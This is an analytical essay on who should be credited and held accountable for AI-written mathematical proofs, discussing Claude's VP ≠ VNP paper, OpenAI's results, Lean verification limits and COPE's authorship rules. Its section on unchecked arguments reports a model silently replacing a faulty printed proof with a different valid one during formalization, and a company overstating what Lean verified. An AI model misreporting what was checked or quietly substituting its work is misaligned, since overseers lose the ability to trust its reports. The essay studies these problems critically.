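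If Mongardi means that outsiders can't detect the difference, that's a serious problem for journals, but a mathematician who found a proof unaided is still its author even if they can't show that they did. The point is stronger if it means that the buyer and the prompter have done the same thing, since both obtained a proof they didn't find. One difference is that a ghostwriter is a person, and somebody else has taken their share of the credit. Another is that the prompter can be open about what happened, while a paper mill's customer is paying for secrecy. On either reading, Anthropic's staff were right not to sign the proof as their own. Mongardi's argument is about what people may claim, so it doesn't show that Claude should sign instead.

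Juhász is less concerned with who makes a discovery. In the Proofs and Prompts essay, the aim of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both do it. Refusing AI's help to preserve the human process would be like cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they value running experiments. Juhász accepts that people may still value a human proof as a human achievement, the way they value handcrafted products. A byline would then work a little like a "handmade" label. The label doesn't affect how useful the object is, but buyers who care about it deserve an accurate one. This need for accuracy supports keeping human names off Claude's proof, and most ways of mentioning Claude would meet it.

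### Authors who decline

People sometimes do the work and choose not to be authors. In one of Gasarch's scenarios, two professors prove a theorem, their student Carol writes it up, and they leave their names off to help her career. Listing only Carol is a poor record of who did what, though many mathematicians would probably find the gesture generous. Anthropic's researchers could have done something similar for Claude, but it would look less generous because their employer owns Claude.

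In another scenario, Alice makes a conjecture and does some work on it. Other people prove it and offer to make her a co-author, but she declines because the final paper is too hard for her to understand. She thinks signing a paper requires understanding it, even though the others consider her contribution sufficient. An Anthropic employee who had suggested the problem to Claude but couldn't follow the proof would have the same reason not to be listed as an author.

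In a third case, Alice has the opposite problem. Two colleagues use Alice's idea in a paper and add Alice as a co-author. Alice later realises that the idea is wrong and asks them to remove Alice's name from the journal version, but they refuse. Alice then proofreads the paper carefully to earn the authorship. If proofreading is enough, Anthropic's researchers have earned authorship too. It seems more likely that Alice is still an author because the colleagues want Alice to be one.

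These people all negotiate authorship by offering it, turning it down or giving it away, so the byline reflects the negotiation as well as the work. Claude isn't known to have had any say in its byline. It couldn't turn down authorship as Alice did, or leave its name off for the sake of a student. Somebody at Anthropic evidently decided for it.

### One prompt

Gasarch's scenarios don't include a case that has since become common. Dana, a mathematician, picks a famous open problem, types "Prove that VP ≠ VNP over every field" and receives a correct 70-page paper the next morning.

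Dana shouldn't sign the paper. Choosing the problem was a contribution of sorts, but researchers had known about this one for 47 years. If Dana had emailed the same sentence to a colleague who then found the proof, nobody would consider Dana a co-author. Dana also paid for the computing time, but funding work doesn't make someone an author. Under CRediT, Dana would be listed for a small part of conceptualization, for funding, and perhaps for resources.

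Whether Dana should be an author depends on what the prompt contained. If Dana had sent a new and interesting conjecture, Dana's claim to authorship would be closer to Alice's, and some mathematicians would offer coauthorship. If the prompt had suggested splitting the problem into two cases with a variant of Strassen's tool and using diagonalization on one of them, Dana would have supplied a central idea and should be an author, even if the prompt was three lines long. The number of prompts is a poor guide to contribution. Jarred Sumner sent Claude repeated messages in August, but they were mostly encouragement.

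Dana could also do the work afterwards. Suppose Dana spends two months studying the 70 pages and rewrites them as ten that a graduate student can follow. By Trombetti's standard this is a substantial contribution. Dana can sign the ten pages as their author and attribute the proof to Claude, as people do when they write expositions of other mathematicians' theorems. This work wouldn't make Dana an author of the original 70 pages.

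## Ways of signing and citing an AI-written proof

In autumn 2026 mathematicians had no settled custom for signing a proof that an AI model had found. Anthropic named its model as the author, and OpenAI named itself. An Anthropic mathematician announced a proof in his own name, and researchers outside the companies signed papers whose arguments and text came largely from AI systems. The bylines differed widely, although people and models often divided the work in similar ways.

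### The model or the company

OpenAI's "VP and VNP are different" makes the easiest comparison, because it proves the same conjecture as Anthropic's paper. By 凤凰网's timing, Anthropic's paper went up on GitHub at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November, when it was still 23 November in the United States, and OpenAI's followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar, with some kind of compression followed by diagonalization, while 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports differences in some key steps. OpenAI proves a slightly weaker lower bound,

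2^(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

where Anthropic's has 4/3 in place of 5/4. If we again set the hidden constant to 1 for illustration, OpenAI's bound passes n^2 at n = 65,536 and Anthropic's at n = 256. Either bound is enough to settle the conjecture. OpenAI's Lean code is about six times as long, at some 440,000 lines.

The byline "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" shows that an AI model wrote the paper, but it leaves out everyone who chose the problem, ran the model or edited the text. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author, which leaves out both those people and the model. A reader who had never heard of OpenAI could take the paper for the work of a team of employees. But OpenAI has staff who can reply to a letter, and its name will still refer to the same organisation after it retires the model.

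OpenAI said it kept human names off its ten earlier results because its system had produced the arguments. By that reasoning, the system should be the author rather than OpenAI. The company may not think of these documents as ordinary papers. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied three other results in October, described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of researchers to understand the results. Organisations often publish data under their own names, so a corporate byline would be natural if the manuscripts are treated as data. But mathematicians cite these manuscripts for their theorems, as they do any other paper.

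A byline also doesn't show when the author found the proof, which matters for priority but not for authorship. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before either company published.

### An employee's name on the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no byline in the usual sense because there is no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November. He begins the note by saying he believes he discovered a proof while working with Claude, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof itself exists only as Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

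The credit therefore depends on how other people describe the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof, expressed full confidence in "Alpöge's proof" and added that "we congratulate him on this achievement". Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude for months, so he has a good claim to authorship by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether he should be the sole author. "Working with Claude" could describe a mathematician who had the main ideas and used Claude to work out the details, or one who steered while Claude had the ideas. If Claude were a person, both readers and Claude would want to know which was true.

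Naming Alpöge also makes Anthropic's part less visible, although Torres reports that Alpöge discussed the timing of the announcement with the company's leadership. Aaronson calls the proof Anthropic's, and *Scientific American* credited an "Anthropic mathematician" in its headline. Aaronson's first post about it, whose title Torres lists, credits "the stochastic parrots", a dismissive nickname for language models that he was using ironically. Within four days, people had credited the same proof to a man, his employer and a type of software. ScienceNet, the Chinese site that carried 张's report on VP and VNP, also ran an article about whose name belongs in the author line of the Riemann proof.

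Anthropic had divided the credit differently in August, when Claude improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic called the result "Claude's paper", and its two mathematicians wrote a separate, informal note that stated the proof concisely for experts. This arrangement is attractive because it credits the model with the proof and the people with explaining it, and it gives experts a text by someone they can question. The press accounts of the VP ≠ VNP release mention no such note.

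### Outsiders who sign and disclose

Most mathematicians who use AI don't work for an AI company, and they usually sign their own papers and disclose what the AI did. One of them is Huanyi Zhou of Tsinghua University, who studies tensors (arrays of numbers like matrices, but with any number of dimensions). Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) relates two ways of measuring how hard a tensor is to compute with. VP ≠ VNP, known as Valiant's conjecture, follows as a consequence, so the conjecture now also has a derivation signed by a single human.

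According to the disclosure, Zhou had been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before 23 November to work on open questions about tensors. One of the main aims was to prove that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes substantially more than n^2 steps. The models produced partial results but not this proof. OpenAI then released several manuscripts with new techniques, including one that proved it. Zhou studied them on 25 November and directed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to learn the techniques and return to the earlier questions. The models "rapidly obtained solutions" to a number of them. GPT-6.2 Sol selected and organised the arguments and prepared the manuscript under Zhou's detailed instructions. Zhou posted the first version on 28 November and "takes full responsibility" for the arguments, the attributions and the final text.

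Zhou's models found arguments and wrote the paper, much as Claude did. The main difference is that Zhou had spent time on these questions beforehand and decided what the models should work on, which is a real contribution. But if a byline had to name whoever found each proof, GPT-6.2 would have a strong claim to be named in this one. Readers can judge this from the paper's disclosure, which lists the models, the order of events and what failed. It is a much better account of the work than Anthropic has given of the VP ≠ VNP paper. However, anyone who sees only a citation will assume that Zhou found the proofs.

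A disclosure can also be as short as two sentences, as in Jizhou Guo's *An n^2 log log n Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits* (2026). The paper proves that computing the permanent takes at least about n^2 × log log n multiplications and divisions when n is large, a bound that Anthropic's theorem has since surpassed. (Jizhou Guo is not the Qi Guo who proposed subtracting whatever standard AI tools can reproduce.) In the first sentence of the disclosure, Guo attributes the proofs and text to "GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude", working under the author's direction, and says that AI models reviewed them. In the second, Guo takes responsibility for the content.

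A reader can't tell from this note which system had which idea, or how much of the direction was mathematical. It gives version numbers for both of OpenAI's models but not for Claude. Claude is the only name in the byline of the VP ≠ VNP paper, but here it is the last of three names in a note before the references. No fact about Claude explains the difference, since Claude may have done anything from finding the central argument to tidying the prose.

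Guo's paper also shows an advantage of a human signature, which is that readers know exactly whom to write to about a wrong attribution. The first version presented one step as a new technique. In the second, Guo attributes the step to classical results by Volker Strassen and Walter Baur, and the paper ends with an email address. An AI company can also correct an attribution, as Anthropic did in August.

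On the day Anthropic released its paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a preprint on ECCC, an online archive for computational complexity research. The preprint presents a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson quotes the three as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

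The ideas in both this preprint and Anthropic's paper came from a model, and people improved the presentation. Khanna, Putterman and Song signed their preprint, while Anthropic's researchers didn't sign theirs. The clearest difference in the work is that the three checked their proof, whereas no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's. If other researchers follow the three's example, a human name on a paper will mean that the person has checked the argument and stands behind it, but will no longer imply that they thought of it. Readers who skip the disclosure will be misled until they get used to this.

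### Ekhad, Bourbaki, Polymath and Knuth

Claude isn't the first machine to be the sole author of a mathematics paper. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as an author since the late 1980s, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name refers to the AT&T 3B1, one of his early computers, as *shalosh* and *ekhad* are Hebrew for "three" and "one". Ekhad is usually a coauthor with Zeilberger, but is the only author of "A very short proof of Dixon's theorem", which appeared in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* in 1990.

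In both cases, a human decided that the machine deserved the credit, and the machine had no say. Zeilberger also kept the name Ekhad when he replaced the hardware, just as Anthropic uses "Claude" for successive models. But Ekhad ran programs based on methods that Zeilberger and other mathematicians had devised, so a person understood why the proofs worked. Other mathematicians could run the programs, and everyone in the field knew that letters to Ekhad should go to Zeilberger. He also wasn't selling Ekhad. The byline was partly a joke and partly a serious argument that computers deserve credit, and both worked even if readers knew who was responsible.

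Nicolas Bourbaki is a different sort of invented author, a name that a group of mostly French mathematicians began using in the 1930s for a long series of textbooks. The group kept its membership officially secret. Like "Claude", the name covers a changing set of contributors, and an outsider can't tell which of them wrote a particular page. But Bourbaki's members argued over every draft in person, so several people understood each book when it came out.

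In a 1957 *Scientific American* article, Paul Halmos told a story about Bourbaki applying to join the American Mathematical Society as an individual. The society's secretary refused and suggested applying as an institution, which cost more. This was sensible, because an author who is really a group should follow the rules for groups. OpenAI's byline would easily fit those rules, but Anthropic's is harder to classify because "Claude" is a personal name for something that is neither a person nor an institution.

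D.H.J. Polymath is also a collective name, but there is nothing secret about it. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, the result in combinatorics that gave the name its initials. Dozens of people contributed in public comments and published the resulting paper under the shared name. Anyone can read the comments to see who had which idea. Anthropic could have done something similar for the VP ≠ VNP paper by publishing the transcripts, as it did in August, and a vague name in the byline would then have mattered much less.

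A newer group has used both a collective name and individual ones. Zhou's bibliography lists a recent paper, "ETH is dead, long live SH", under the names of the MIT Hardness Group and seven people. An AI company could sign in the same way, naming the model first and then the staff who worked on the paper, provided that the staff had done enough to count as authors.

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, instead credited Claude in the title of a paper he wrote himself. In early 2026, Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem about splitting a certain network into three round trips that each visit every point once. A friend, Filip Stappers, gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a construction that works for networks of odd size. Knuth proved that the construction is correct and published it in a paper called "Claude's Cycles". "Claude's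 Cycles" names the exact version of the model and describes how it searched.

This resembles the way mathematicians name a theorem or an algorithm after the person who discovered it. It also has a practical advantage over a disclosure, because a title appears in every citation. A reader who sees "Claude's Cycles" in a reference list learns that Claude was involved, whereas a citation of Zhou's paper doesn't mention GPT-6.2. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka used a similar title in October for "Exposition of OpenAI's matrix multiplication in exponent 9/4", another paper that Zhou cites.

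To follow Knuth's example, though, Anthropic would have needed a mathematician willing to work through the argument and write a new paper about it. Claude supplied the construction for "Claude's Cycles", but Knuth wrote the proof and understood all of it. The VP ≠ VNP paper was written entirely by Claude, including the proof.

### How other people name the author

Zhou's paper formally cites the VP ≠ VNP paper. The bibliography gives the author as "Claude (Anthropic)", followed by the title and the preprint's number on Hexagon. The entry's key is Ant26b, in which 26 stands for the year and "Ant" for Anthropic, as if the company's name were the author's surname. Only the key appears in the body of the paper, so the in-text citation credits Anthropic without naming Claude.

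The same bibliography has one other entry under Claude, for the October paper on 3-SAT, the logic problem at the centre of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It has 13 entries under OpenAI, including "VP and VNP are different". Jizhou Guo also lists OpenAI as an author. Each citation uses the name that the company put on its own work. Researchers normally cite a byline as it appears, whether or not they agree with it.

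People are less consistent when they aren't copying a byline. Two of the papers in Zhou's bibliography analyse the method in the October paper. Carlos Stein Naves de Brito's title calls it "the Claude 3-SAT algorithm", while Ruhollah Majdoddin's calls it "Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm". The wording varies in the same way for VP ≠ VNP:

| Writer | Type of text | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
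| Zhou | Research paper | "Claude (Anthropic)", under the key Ant26b |
| Computational Complexity | Blog post | Anthropic |
| Aaronson | Blog post | Anthropic |
| Quanta Magazine | News item | Anthropic |
| Faisal | News report | Claude |
| 凤凰网 | News report | Claude |
| 张 | News report | Claude for the work, Anthropic for the release |

Three of the seven credit Anthropic, two credit Claude and two name both. The selection is small and includes only one research paper, Zhou's, so it can't show which form will become usual.

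The three that credit Anthropic come from the writers closest to mathematics and computer science. Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity refers to "the Anthropic paper" and never mentions Claude. Fortnow, Aaronson and Quanta don't comment on the byline, so their wording isn't evidence that experts reject Claude as an author. They had simpler reasons to write "Anthropic". The company released the paper, and Aaronson and Quanta were comparing it with an OpenAI paper for which they had no model name. Quanta also calls the two results "AI proofs", which makes their origin clear. People often use institutions' names this way, as when they say that CERN discovered the Higgs boson without meaning that CERN is the author of a particular paper.

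Inconsistent names cause more trouble in formal citations. If some researchers cite the paper under Claude and others under Anthropic, a database may list it as two separate works and split its citation count between them. Claude is also a common first name and an occasional surname, so a search for it will return many human authors. Including the preprint number solves most of these problems, because it identifies the paper regardless of the name used.

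However, a number identifies only the paper, so readers can't tell from it whether the same model wrote both papers that Zhou lists under "Claude (Anthropic)".

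## Accountability: who answers for the proof

However people cite the VP ≠ VNP paper, some readers will eventually want to put a question or a complaint to its author. The standard argument against AI authors starts from this. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on disputes and misconduct, made the argument in a position statement in February 2023, after several research papers had listed ChatGPT as an author:

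1. An author must be able to take responsibility for the work.
2. An AI system can't take responsibility for work.
3. So an AI system can't be an author.

COPE supports the second step by pointing out that an AI system isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE adds that people who use AI in a paper are fully responsible for all of it, including the parts the AI produced.

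The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but "take responsibility" can mean either answering for a paper, such as by explaining a step or correcting an error, or bearing the consequences if something is wrong. A model can do a good deal of the answering, but it's much harder to see how it could bear the consequences. This is close to Pennock's objection that nobody can hold an AI agent morally responsible.

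COPE also assumes that a paper has a human author who can take responsibility for what the AI did. If a journal deletes ChatGPT from an ordinary byline, the people who used it are still listed, but if Anthropic deleted Claude from "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC", only the company's name would remain. So even if COPE is right that Claude shouldn't be the author, somebody still has to answer for the paper.

### What an author has to answer for

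An author's responsibility for a mathematics paper includes at least six duties. The last column below is based on published accounts of the release, so it would omit any commitments Anthropic has made privately.

| Duty | Who could perform it for this paper | Has anyone undertaken to? |
|---|---|---|
| Vouch for correctness | Lean for the formal theorem, a specialist for the rest | Partly: Anthropic published the machine checks |
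| Explain the argument | Anyone who has studied it, or another AI model | No |
| Correct mistakes | Anthropic | No |
| Credit earlier work | Anthropic, with Claude's help | No |
| Declare interests | Anthropic | Only by putting its name in the byline |
| Face sanctions | Anthropic and its staff | No |

Claude could help with the first four, but outsiders would have to go through Anthropic for any of them, because they have no access to the model that wrote the paper. A model also can't publish a correction unless somebody gives it control of the files.

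### What the Lean check establishes

Anthropic has done the most work on correctness, mainly through Lean. A Lean proof starts with definitions of terms such as "field", "arithmetic circuit" and "size". The formal statement then expresses the theorem using those definitions. The rest of the code proves the theorem and all the smaller results it depends on.

Lean turns the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows from the definitions, from results it has already accepted, or from Lean's few basic axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Two simple ways to cheat are to write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, which makes Lean accept the step provisionally, and to add a convenient new axiom. Both are easy to detect, because a single command lists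 everything a theorem assumes without proof.

A bug in the kernel could still make it accept an invalid proof. The second checker, nanoda, guards against this by rechecking the finished proof with its own code. Both programs would accept a false theorem only if each had a flaw that the same proof exploited, so the two checks leave almost no room for doubt about the formal theorem. Faisal reports that the nanoda check is part of the repository's continuous integration, which reruns tests automatically when the files change.

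But both programs take the formal statement as given. Neither reads the 70-page paper, so neither can detect that the formal statement differs from the printed theorem. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, says the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee is "that the statement means what the mathematician meant". A third checker wouldn't help, since it would start from the same statement. Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem takes a reader who understands both.

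### A formal statement that is too weak

An invented example shows how a mismatch can arise. Suppose a paper contains the theorem that the numbers of red and blue cars in a car park never differ by more than 10. The author writes it in Lean using natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on:

Printed theorem: |red − blue| ≤ 10

Formal statement: red − blue ≤ 10

The author has forgotten the absolute value. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean gives 0 for any subtraction that would go below zero, including 5 − 500. A car park with 5 red cars and 500 blue ones therefore violates the printed theorem but satisfies the formal one. Lean and nanoda could both accept a correct proof of the formal statement even though the printed theorem was false.

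Lean has other conventions like this. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a text defines a quantity using the smallest number with a certain property, but no number has that property. The definition is meaningless, but Lean accepts a translation of it because its library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

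In a theorem about circuits, the definitions need the most care. If a Lean definition left out a circuit's ability to reuse intermediate results, the formal theorem would apply only to a weaker kind of circuit, even though every step of the proof would still be valid. A formal statement can also be too weak if it contains an extra assumption or covers only some cases, such as fields in which 1 + 1 isn't 0. Nobody has reported such a fault in the VP ≠ VNP files.

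Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem takes much less work than reading 73,000 lines of code. A specialist needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which would probably take a few days at most. The check was easier still for Fermat's Last Theorem, because anyone who remembers school algebra can compare the one-line formal statement with the theorem. Anthropic reports that humans wrote that line, and that Claude agents wrote everything else and checked one another's statements. VP and VNP need more definitions, so an expert reader is more valuable there.

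A formal statement can match the official version of a problem and still leave experts unsatisfied. In the *Scientific American* article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett explains that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, seems eligible for a $1-million prize only through a controversial loophole. This is less likely to be a problem for VP ≠ VNP, because researchers have used much the same definitions for decades and can look them up without asking the author.

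### How good are AI readers?

Anthropic's README is frank about this gap, which the company left to AI readers to check.

The best evidence for distrusting such readers comes from Meta. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean accepted the code, and other AI systems did most of the checking that it was faithful to the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. For one book, Meta's paper reported a 56% success rate on the target statements, but Jack McCarthy found a failure the AI checkers had missed, writing that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized".

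Translating 26 books is a different task from getting one theorem right, though, because a company that cares about a single statement can have many AI readers check it from different angles. The same paper contains evidence that AI readers can be good at finding mistranslations. Its three authors told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in one lemma of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under four minutes it found a real one and located it in both the written proof and the Lean code. The model had been told where to look, but the result still suggests that a sceptical instruction matters a lot. The accounts of Anthropic's README don't describe the instructions its AI readers had.

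The AI readers may well have compared the two versions correctly, but nobody has agreed to answer for any mistake they may have made. A mathematician who signs a statement that the versions match stakes their reputation on it.

### The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Outsiders have had longer to examine Anthropic's earlier Claude-signed paper, on 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that every algorithm still needs exponential time in the worst case, at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed number δ above zero.

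Novaknown reports that an Anthropic model found a faster algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". OpenAI's model found one the same day, and both companies announced their refutations on 26 October. Their papers give the same running time:

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The symbol O means "at most some constant times". As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ, which refutes the hypothesis.

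OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm:

2^(O(n × (log log n)^2 / √(log n)))

If we set the hidden constants to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the printed bound is below 2^n for every n above 65,536. The bound that Lean checked stays below 2^n only once n passes 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Both bounds refute ETH, because only the behaviour for very large n matters, but the theorem in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the one Lean checked.

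Novaknown takes this from OpenAI's document on the scope of its Lean files, which notes that the manuscript has the sharper bound. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, also concluded independently that the Lean statement is a correct version of the intended result with a weaker bound. The note is dated 27 October, one day after the announcement, which shows how quickly a specialist can check a formal statement.

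According to Novaknown, both companies told *Science* that Lean had formally verified their results. OpenAI's claim was a small exaggeration. The company had disclosed the difference in its repository, but few readers of a news article would look there. A human author who made the same claim to *Science* would expect colleagues to ask about it, and it would help to know whom to ask in this case too.

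Anthropic's Lean proof does cover its main theorem, but it shared a different gap with OpenAI's. Both companies' Lean code measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers gave running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcement and reported on 6 November that new machine checks had closed the gap for both proofs. Toledo's tools rely on Claude agents, and Toledo adds that approval by one of them "is not human approval". No machine can confirm that the formal version of ETH matches the textbook version, a judgement Toledo calls "a reading, not a theorem".

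Anthropic's 3-SAT paper acknowledges that, when Claude wrote it, no person was known to have checked the short file containing the formal statement. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Outsiders did much of what a human author would normally have done before publication. They did it well but had no duty to, and Anthropic can't count on volunteers for every paper.

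OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They agreed to study the proof in public and took no payment, but warned at the outset that nobody should treat their participation as "certification of the claim". Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers for its paper.

### A true theorem with an unchecked argument

Even if the formal statement matches the printed theorem exactly, Lean hasn't checked the printed proof. Bastounis and colleagues make this their main point. In one of their examples, the theorem is that

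x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The supposed proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The three gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. Without mentioning the error, the model found the correct factorisation and produced code that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original proof was correct.

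This happens because AI systems usually write formal proofs by drafting Lean code from the printed argument, running it, and revising it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, so if a printed step is faulty, or merely hard to formalize, the easiest solution may be to use a different argument. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a method for grading proofs, treats this as a separate problem from statement fidelity. A formal check has to address the same step as the printed proof and also express that step correctly.

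Bastounis and colleagues found at least two places where the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper departs from the text. The first is an estimate that uses the derivatives of one function (the input) to control a related function (the output). The printed version needs four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the output. The closest Lean version needs five more, which makes it a weaker result. In the second place, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

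These mismatches don't affect the theorem, and the three explicitly make no claim that OpenAI's printed proof is wrong. The four-derivative estimate looks sound. It depends on the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid. The number of grid points at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean code seems to use a less efficient argument to get a bound that is good enough.

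Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system could translate all mathematical texts faithfully, because deciding whether an arbitrary definition makes sense can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to a system that must handle every possible text, so it has little bearing on one paper about arithmetic circuits, whose definitions experts already understand.

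Their paper doesn't discuss the VP ≠ VNP proof, which came out the following month, and nobody seems to have replied to the paper directly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions it but takes a more relaxed view. Gasarch writes that Lean has a good track record, although AI proofs take it into "uncharted territory", and that people will eventually read the proofs, understand them and fix them where necessary. That prediction seems right. In the meantime, a mathematician who uses an intermediate result from Claude's 70 pages in their own paper is relying on text that no mathematician had checked when Anthropic released it, unless they find the corresponding Lean result and compare the two.

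Anthropic could reduce this risk without anyone checking the whole argument by hand if it published a "blueprint" that links each printed lemma to its Lean version, as many formalization projects do. Readers could then see where the two differ, though someone would still have to be accountable for the links.

### Explaining, correcting and giving credit

The duty to explain a proof is the easiest to pass on to others. OpenAI's first version of its ETH proof was "completely unreadable", according to the *Science* report that Novaknown quotes, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Gasarch writes that when OpenAI published a hard-to-read proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem about the limits of computation, Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't thought of doing the same. An AI model can evidently explain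 a proof that a rival company's model found, so readers depend less on the author for an explanation than they used to.

Corrections are harder to delegate. In 2015 László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Harald Helfgott found a serious error 14 months later and knew whom to tell. Babai had good reason to act quickly. He publicly withdrew the main claim in January 2017 and restored it with a repaired argument within a week.

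The Lean proof makes a similar error in the theorem almost impossible, but the text could still contain a broken lemma or a misleading definition. Anthropic publishes the files as a research artifact that it doesn't maintain. Companies often attach such a notice to research code, but for a mathematics paper it means that nobody has promised to publish an erratum. Anthropic might still publish one if somebody found a mistake, as it did when it replaced Claude's zeta-function paper in August.

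In the August case, Anthropic also didn't mention a mathematician's earlier work on the techniques, and later acknowledged the mathematician. A missing credit is worse than a broken lemma in one respect, because it wrongs a particular person. Lean can't detect it, because a proof that uses someone's idea without naming them is still valid. Claude could search the literature and draft an apology, but the person wronged would want the apology to come from someone who could have prevented the omission.

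COPE is right that Claude can't declare interests in the usual sense. That hardly matters here, because the byline makes Anthropic's commercial interest obvious. A formal declaration would be useful mainly for disclosing less visible facts, such as whether the company timed the release with a competitor in mind.

### What could happen to Claude?

Researchers who publish careless or dishonest work can lose their colleagues' trust, their funding or their job. These penalties encourage care, and many people also think they are deserved. None of them has an obvious equivalent for Claude. Anthropic could stop using the model, but it retires its models anyway. It could train later models to be more careful, which would help readers but be more like repairing a product than punishing an author.

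A model may not need the threat of punishment if its training has already made it careful, just as most mathematicians have reasons to be careful besides fear for their careers. But colleagues also use someone's record to judge whether they are reliable, and "Claude" covers too many models for its record to mean much. Anthropic's record is more informative. The company could also lose customers over an embarrassing error in a famous paper, which gives it a strong motive to check the next one.

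### Dead authors and very large groups

COPE's first premise, that an author must be able to take responsibility, has familiar exceptions, such as posthumous papers. Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920, and a paper of his on partitions appeared in 1921. He couldn't explain or correct anything in it, but removing his name would have been absurd. G.H. Hardy, who had extracted the paper from Ramanujan's manuscripts, could answer for it without being its author.

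A defender of COPE can say that Ramanujan was a responsible person when he did the work, whereas Claude never was. That difference is real, and it matters if authorship is partly a moral status. It matters less to a reader with a question about a lemma, who would have had to write to Hardy in any case. But the example depends on Hardy, so it supports naming Claude as the author only if somebody takes his role.

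Very large collaborations raise the opposite problem, because they have many living authors but none who can answer for everything. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson lists 5,154 people. An expert on one part of a particle detector may know very little about the statistics. Under the ICMJE criteria, each author should be accountable for all aspects of the work, but no one could do that alone for this paper. So readers rely on the collaboration, which has internal reviews and elected leaders.

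Such organisations can also suffer consequences. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration, more than 150 physicists, reported neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, and later traced most of the effect to a loose cable. Two of its leaders resigned in March 2012 after a vote of no confidence. A group can therefore answer for a paper if particular people within it have agreed to represent it. Anthropic has presumably put somebody in charge of its mathematics releases, but the byline doesn't identify them, and readers don't know whether that person accepted any responsibility for this paper.

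### Can a machine check replace a signature?

An author's signature has never been very good evidence that a theorem is true. In the early 1990s Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional structures in topology. Carlos Simpson announced in 1998 that it couldn't be right, but Voevodsky remained confident in the original proof until 2013, when he accepted that it was wrong. Both authors were alive, competent and easy to reach throughout. Experiences like this helped make Voevodsky a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

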